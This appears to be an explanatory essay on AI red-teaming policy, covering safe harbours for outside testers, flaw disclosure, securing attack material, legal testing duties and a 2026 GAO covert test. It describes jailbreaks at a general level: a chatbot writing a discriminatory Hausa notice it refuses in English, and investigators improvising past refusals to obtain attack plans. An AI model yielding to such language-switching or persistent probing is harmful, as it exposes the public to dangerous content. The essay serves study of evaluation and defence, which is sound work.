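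The model's replies sometimes need stricter control than the prompts. An adversarial prompt loses its value once it stops working, but accurate instructions for making a poison remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model. For most toxicity research, a team could publish the prompt, a label and a short description of the reply. Researchers comparing judges need the replies themselves, so a team could release the insults to them after removing any dangerous instructions.

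## Who may test a model, and how are attack methods kept under control?

Testers working for a company have permission to red-team its chatbot, but an outside researcher who sends the same prompts may be breaking the company's rules. Those rules often forbid asking for the harmful replies that red-teaming tries to elicit.

### What the terms of service forbid

A company's usage policy lists what people may not ask its model to do. Its terms of service make that policy a contract, so the company can sue anyone who breaks it or close their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies wrote these terms to deter abusers, but the terms also ruled out testing whether a model would produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images.

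The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of public-interest testers. One was an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator copied existing pictures. The company suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and they have difficulty opening a new account if the company also blocks their credit card and email address. Of the seven developers, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process.

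Losing an account also ends any other research that depends on the model, so researchers become cautious. According to Longpre and colleagues, some study milder attacks than they would like, or share their findings only with friends. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and attack on their own computers. That may be one reason Llama appears in so many studies of judges and repairs. These observations come from informal conversations among Longpre's team and their colleagues, and the team acknowledges that the sample leaves out people who were too worried to start.

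US law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Lawyers disagree about whether an adversarial prompt counts as either. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 to study bias in generative AI, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress did not grant one.

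### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. The company would treat their research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it and, if someone else sued the testers, make it known that they had acted in good faith. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and would restore any account it suspends by mistake.

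In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding could therefore withdraw the protection when the researcher most needed it. Longpre and colleagues would not leave this decision to the company alone. The safe harbour they propose covers only civil lawsuits, so a tester who produced illegal images could still face prosecution.

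A technical safe harbour is harder to run because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an abuser's. One option is to approve researchers in advance. Universities, nonprofits or a government programme would vet them and give them traceable access keys, and each organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. Meta has shared social media data with researchers in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. The other option is to let suspended researchers appeal. The company would decide by published criteria within a fixed time and give its reasons.

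Approving researchers in advance works badly if companies accept only a few partners or exclude their critics. Reviewing researchers later lets anyone start, but someone whose account is suspended may have no access while the appeal is pending.

### What companies and legislators have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, but it remained unclear which activities this covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same study, concludes that none of the seven developers offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

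On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that organisations adopting it agree to treat such research as authorised and not take legal action. They also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research, and they can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop.

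These promises closely resemble the legal safe harbour proposed in 2024, and shared wording saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each company. But they bind only the organisations that adopt them, and an organisation that promises only not to sue can still close a researcher's account.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving user data alone and respecting the company's disclosure policy. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

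US legislators have done less for outside testers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged bug bounties and legal protections for security research but not for AI safety research. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Researchers may learn more about a company's own testing through such laws, but the laws don't restore suspended accounts. Britain's new defence for authorised testers is limited to a few kinds of illegal material.

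### One flaw report, step by step

Suppose a researcher in Kano, Nigeria, finds that a chatbot will write a notice in Hausa telling landlords to reject tenants from a certain ethnic group, though it refuses the same request in English. She wants the developer to fix this.

She first collects evidence. One recorded example is often enough for an ordinary software bug, such as a website that shows another customer's invoice when someone changes a number in the address, because the bug appears every time. Chatbots are less consistent, so she sends the request 20 times and gets the notice eight times. If the tries are independent, the true rate is probably between 19% and 64%. She saves every reply with the date, settings and model version, and asks a second Hausa speaker to label the replies without seeing her labels. She also records whether she used the company's app or connected to the model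 directly, since the two may have different filters.

Next she has to explain how serious the flaw is. Security teams usually judge a bug by what an attacker gains from it and how easily. Here nobody breaks into anything, and a reviewer reading an English translation may see only a rude notice. Her report should say that the request needed no special trick, that tens of millions of people speak Hausa, and that landlords could post the notice unchanged. Developers may still rate the flaw differently, because no severity scale for such harm is widely accepted.

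Finding the right recipient for a report can be difficult. A company whose bug bounty covers only unauthorised access may reject it. Longpre and colleagues found that disclosure processes, and even the chance of getting a reply, varied greatly between companies. If the researcher had been using a bank's chatbot built on another company's model, she would need to tell both companies, since the bank writes the chatbot's instructions and the developer trains the model.

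Other developers' models may also write the Hausa notice, and someone has to try the request on each one to find out. There is no list to check, as there often is for products that contain the same faulty software. One company's safe harbour doesn't protect the researcher when she tests another company's model. A university or government institute with permission from several developers could run these tests for her and pass on the results.

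She and the developer then agree on a deadline, usually 90 days. That figure comes from software security, where a company can write a patch and send it to every user. A chatbot developer might block her exact wording within a day but need months to make the model refuse similar requests, so she and the developer should agree in advance on what counts as fixed.

When the deadline passes, she can publish the language, the kind of harm, the result of eight in 20, the dates and the developer's response. If the prompt still works, she can leave out its exact wording. She should name the model version, because the developer may replace it without notice, and then nobody will be able to repeat her test. Longpre and colleagues list continued access to an unchanged model among the things researchers need.

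### Keeping attack material under control

Invited testers may receive material more dangerous than any prompt, such as a model without safeguards. Anyone who steals such a model can get harmful answers just by asking for them. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute test models without safeguards, prototypes of its safeguard systems and internal guidance on its safety work. Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to its Claude models and to its system for detecting jailbreaks.

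The usual controls come from computer security. An organisation checks who its testers are and writes down which models, harms and languages they may test, and until when. If a tester assigned to study insults in Malay starts collecting instructions for explosives, a supervisor can then see that the work is outside those limits.

Limiting how many people can access the attack methods makes a leak less likely. If each person with access had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 people and about 5% with five. Logs of who opened or copied a file help trace a leak. But logs that record full prompts contain the attacks, so they need the same protection as the original files.

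Attacker models need additional rules because they can write new prompts when the old ones stop working. An attacker model should run on an isolated system that can reach only the models approved for testing and that limits how many messages it can send. The organisation should also decide in advance who may copy the attacker model and when to delete it, since it could otherwise remain on a shared drive for years after the test ends.

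Deleting attack material reduces the risk of theft but can destroy evidence. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. A developer that deletes all its transcripts after 90 days may be unable to show what it knew before an incident. It could instead delete the working copies and keep one encrypted copy that two people have to open together.

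There is little published evidence on how well these controls protect red-team data. Companies could test them, for example by putting a different harmless marker prompt in each tester's copy of a dataset. If a marker turned up on a jailbreak forum, the company would know whose copy had leaked. Security teams have used similar traps for years to trace stolen documents.

### Legal duties to test

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to red-team. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must run and document adversarial tests to find and reduce that risk. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

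Under the Act, which Longpre and colleagues quote, developers must also give the authorities a detailed description of their "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The "and/or" allows a company to rely on its own staff. Signatories to the code of practice, however, generally agree to involve independent outside evaluators as well, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

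The Act's article on adversarial testing doesn't mention languages. A developer could find and document serious risks in English without testing any prompts in Maltese, one of the EU's official languages. The duty also may not cover toxicity, because it applies to systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect society as a whole. California's law is narrower still. It covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not apply to a chatbot that insults people in Hausa.

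The US federal government relies mainly on guidance and agreements. A 2023 executive order required the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration later expanded a programme in which government scientists test unreleased models to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, as Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*.

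Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. Singapore has paid more attention to languages than most governments, but it has organised tests rather than required developers to run them.

### Who runs the tests?

Even a government institute may have little control over a test it takes part in. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an independent evaluator as one that can choose its methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. It must also be able to repeat its tests and continue working after the current project ends.

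They separate control over the design of a test from control over the means to run it. The institute that controls the design decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while the one that controls the means has the computers, the money and access to the models.

In the joint test of ten languages, Singapore ran every test on its own platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Kenya's institute labelled and analysed the Swahili replies. In a later joint test of AI agents, it wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Four institutes, including Kenya's, contributed substantially to the design of that later test without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one of them with no record of running a model.

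Wealth alone doesn't explain which countries run the models. Canada labelled and analysed replies in Cantonese and Farsi, but it has no documented role in running models in any of the three joint tests. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. The division of work can still affect the results, because automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the people most likely to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools.

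Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Only two, by Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African team behind the SAfriSenti dataset, reached a high level of independence. Both teams controlled the design of their evaluations and the means to run them. The teams behind three other African-led benchmarks depended on outside providers for model access or computing credits, and reached only partial independence. This result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, a team that relies on free credits from a developer may hesitate to publish results that could put its next grant at risk.

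AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for access, computing power, time and control over the findings. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all of these conditions, though Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint tests to get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish.

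### Do access rules protect companies or the public?

Companies have reason to control who tests their models, since some people who claim to be researchers will be abusers. But control also lets a company favour testers it likes. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. Applicants without such contacts sometimes got no reply, and a company can exclude critics this way without openly rejecting them.

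Supporters of safe harbours reply that protection would depend on what testers do, not on who they are. Someone who sells the hateful posts a chatbot produces, or never reports the flaw, would lose the protection and could be sued. This defence is convincing because a legal safe harbour doesn't give abusers any new ability. They can already send the same prompts, and few of them would want to explain their conduct to a court.

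This argument is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because an abuser can use an account that stays open. Suppose 1,000 suspended users appeal and only 20 are researchers. If reviewers recognise 95% of the researchers and wrongly accept 2% of the others, they will restore the accounts of 19 researchers and about 20 other people. Requiring evidence from before the suspension, such as a dated flaw report or a registered research plan, would reduce the number of wrongly restored accounts. It would also help researchers without a famous employer, since anyone can date a report.

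Who may test a model should also depend on the level of access. Anyone acting in good faith should be able to test a public chatbot without fear of a lawsuit, because the public already uses it. Testers of a model without safeguards should be strictly vetted, but someone other than its developer should have a say in who passes. Universities or public institutes could do this, as long as they don't all come from the same few countries.

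### The covert tests of 2026

In November 2026, news outlets reported that four popular chatbots had helped US government investigators plan terrorist attacks. The original report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. The GAO dated the report 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November.

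Investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 without telling the developers. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb and the other two to a scenario about the electrical grid. All four sometimes refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced information for an attack in less than 12 hours. Experts then helped check whether the information was good enough to use.

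FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that two chatbots had suggested drone attacks on the grid, but the GAO lists one drone attack and one firearm attack. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) described both methods correctly.

The tests show that each chatbot could fail, but not how often. The GAO ran one test on each, in one scenario, and a method that works only 5% of the time could still succeed once. The tests also don't show which chatbot is safest, because the GAO identified them only by letters and gave them different tasks. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop.

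The GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure how much time the chatbots save, investigators could give the same task to people who have only a search engine.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, the investigators began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded only when they improvised in response to the replies. A test using only the prepared prompts would have given every chatbot a perfect score.

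Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that three fell short of its current policies. That is an attack success rate of 0.9% per reply. The investigators still got what they wanted from ChatGPT, so the rate per investigation is one out of one. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant when a user can keep asking and needs only a few useful answers.

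The GAO kept tight control of its attack material. It withheld the prompts, redacted a timeline that one chatbot had written, and replaced an image with a modified version and a map with a simulation. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the tests. But the investigators discussed the tests with all four companies, so the developers could respond before the public release.

An academic team would have struggled to do the same. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and after the tests one company suspended the account they had used. If the tests had needed advance approval, the company would have known which accounts belonged to testers and might have treated them differently from the public's. Covert testers need protection that applies afterwards, based on how they behaved and what they did with the results.

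All four companies told the GAO they would keep improving their safeguards and, according to FedScoop, said their products had already improved since the spring. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold a hearing on AI risks soon after the new Congress begins in January, Mascaro reports. She could ask the investigators to repeat the tests before the hearing, using both old and new prompts.
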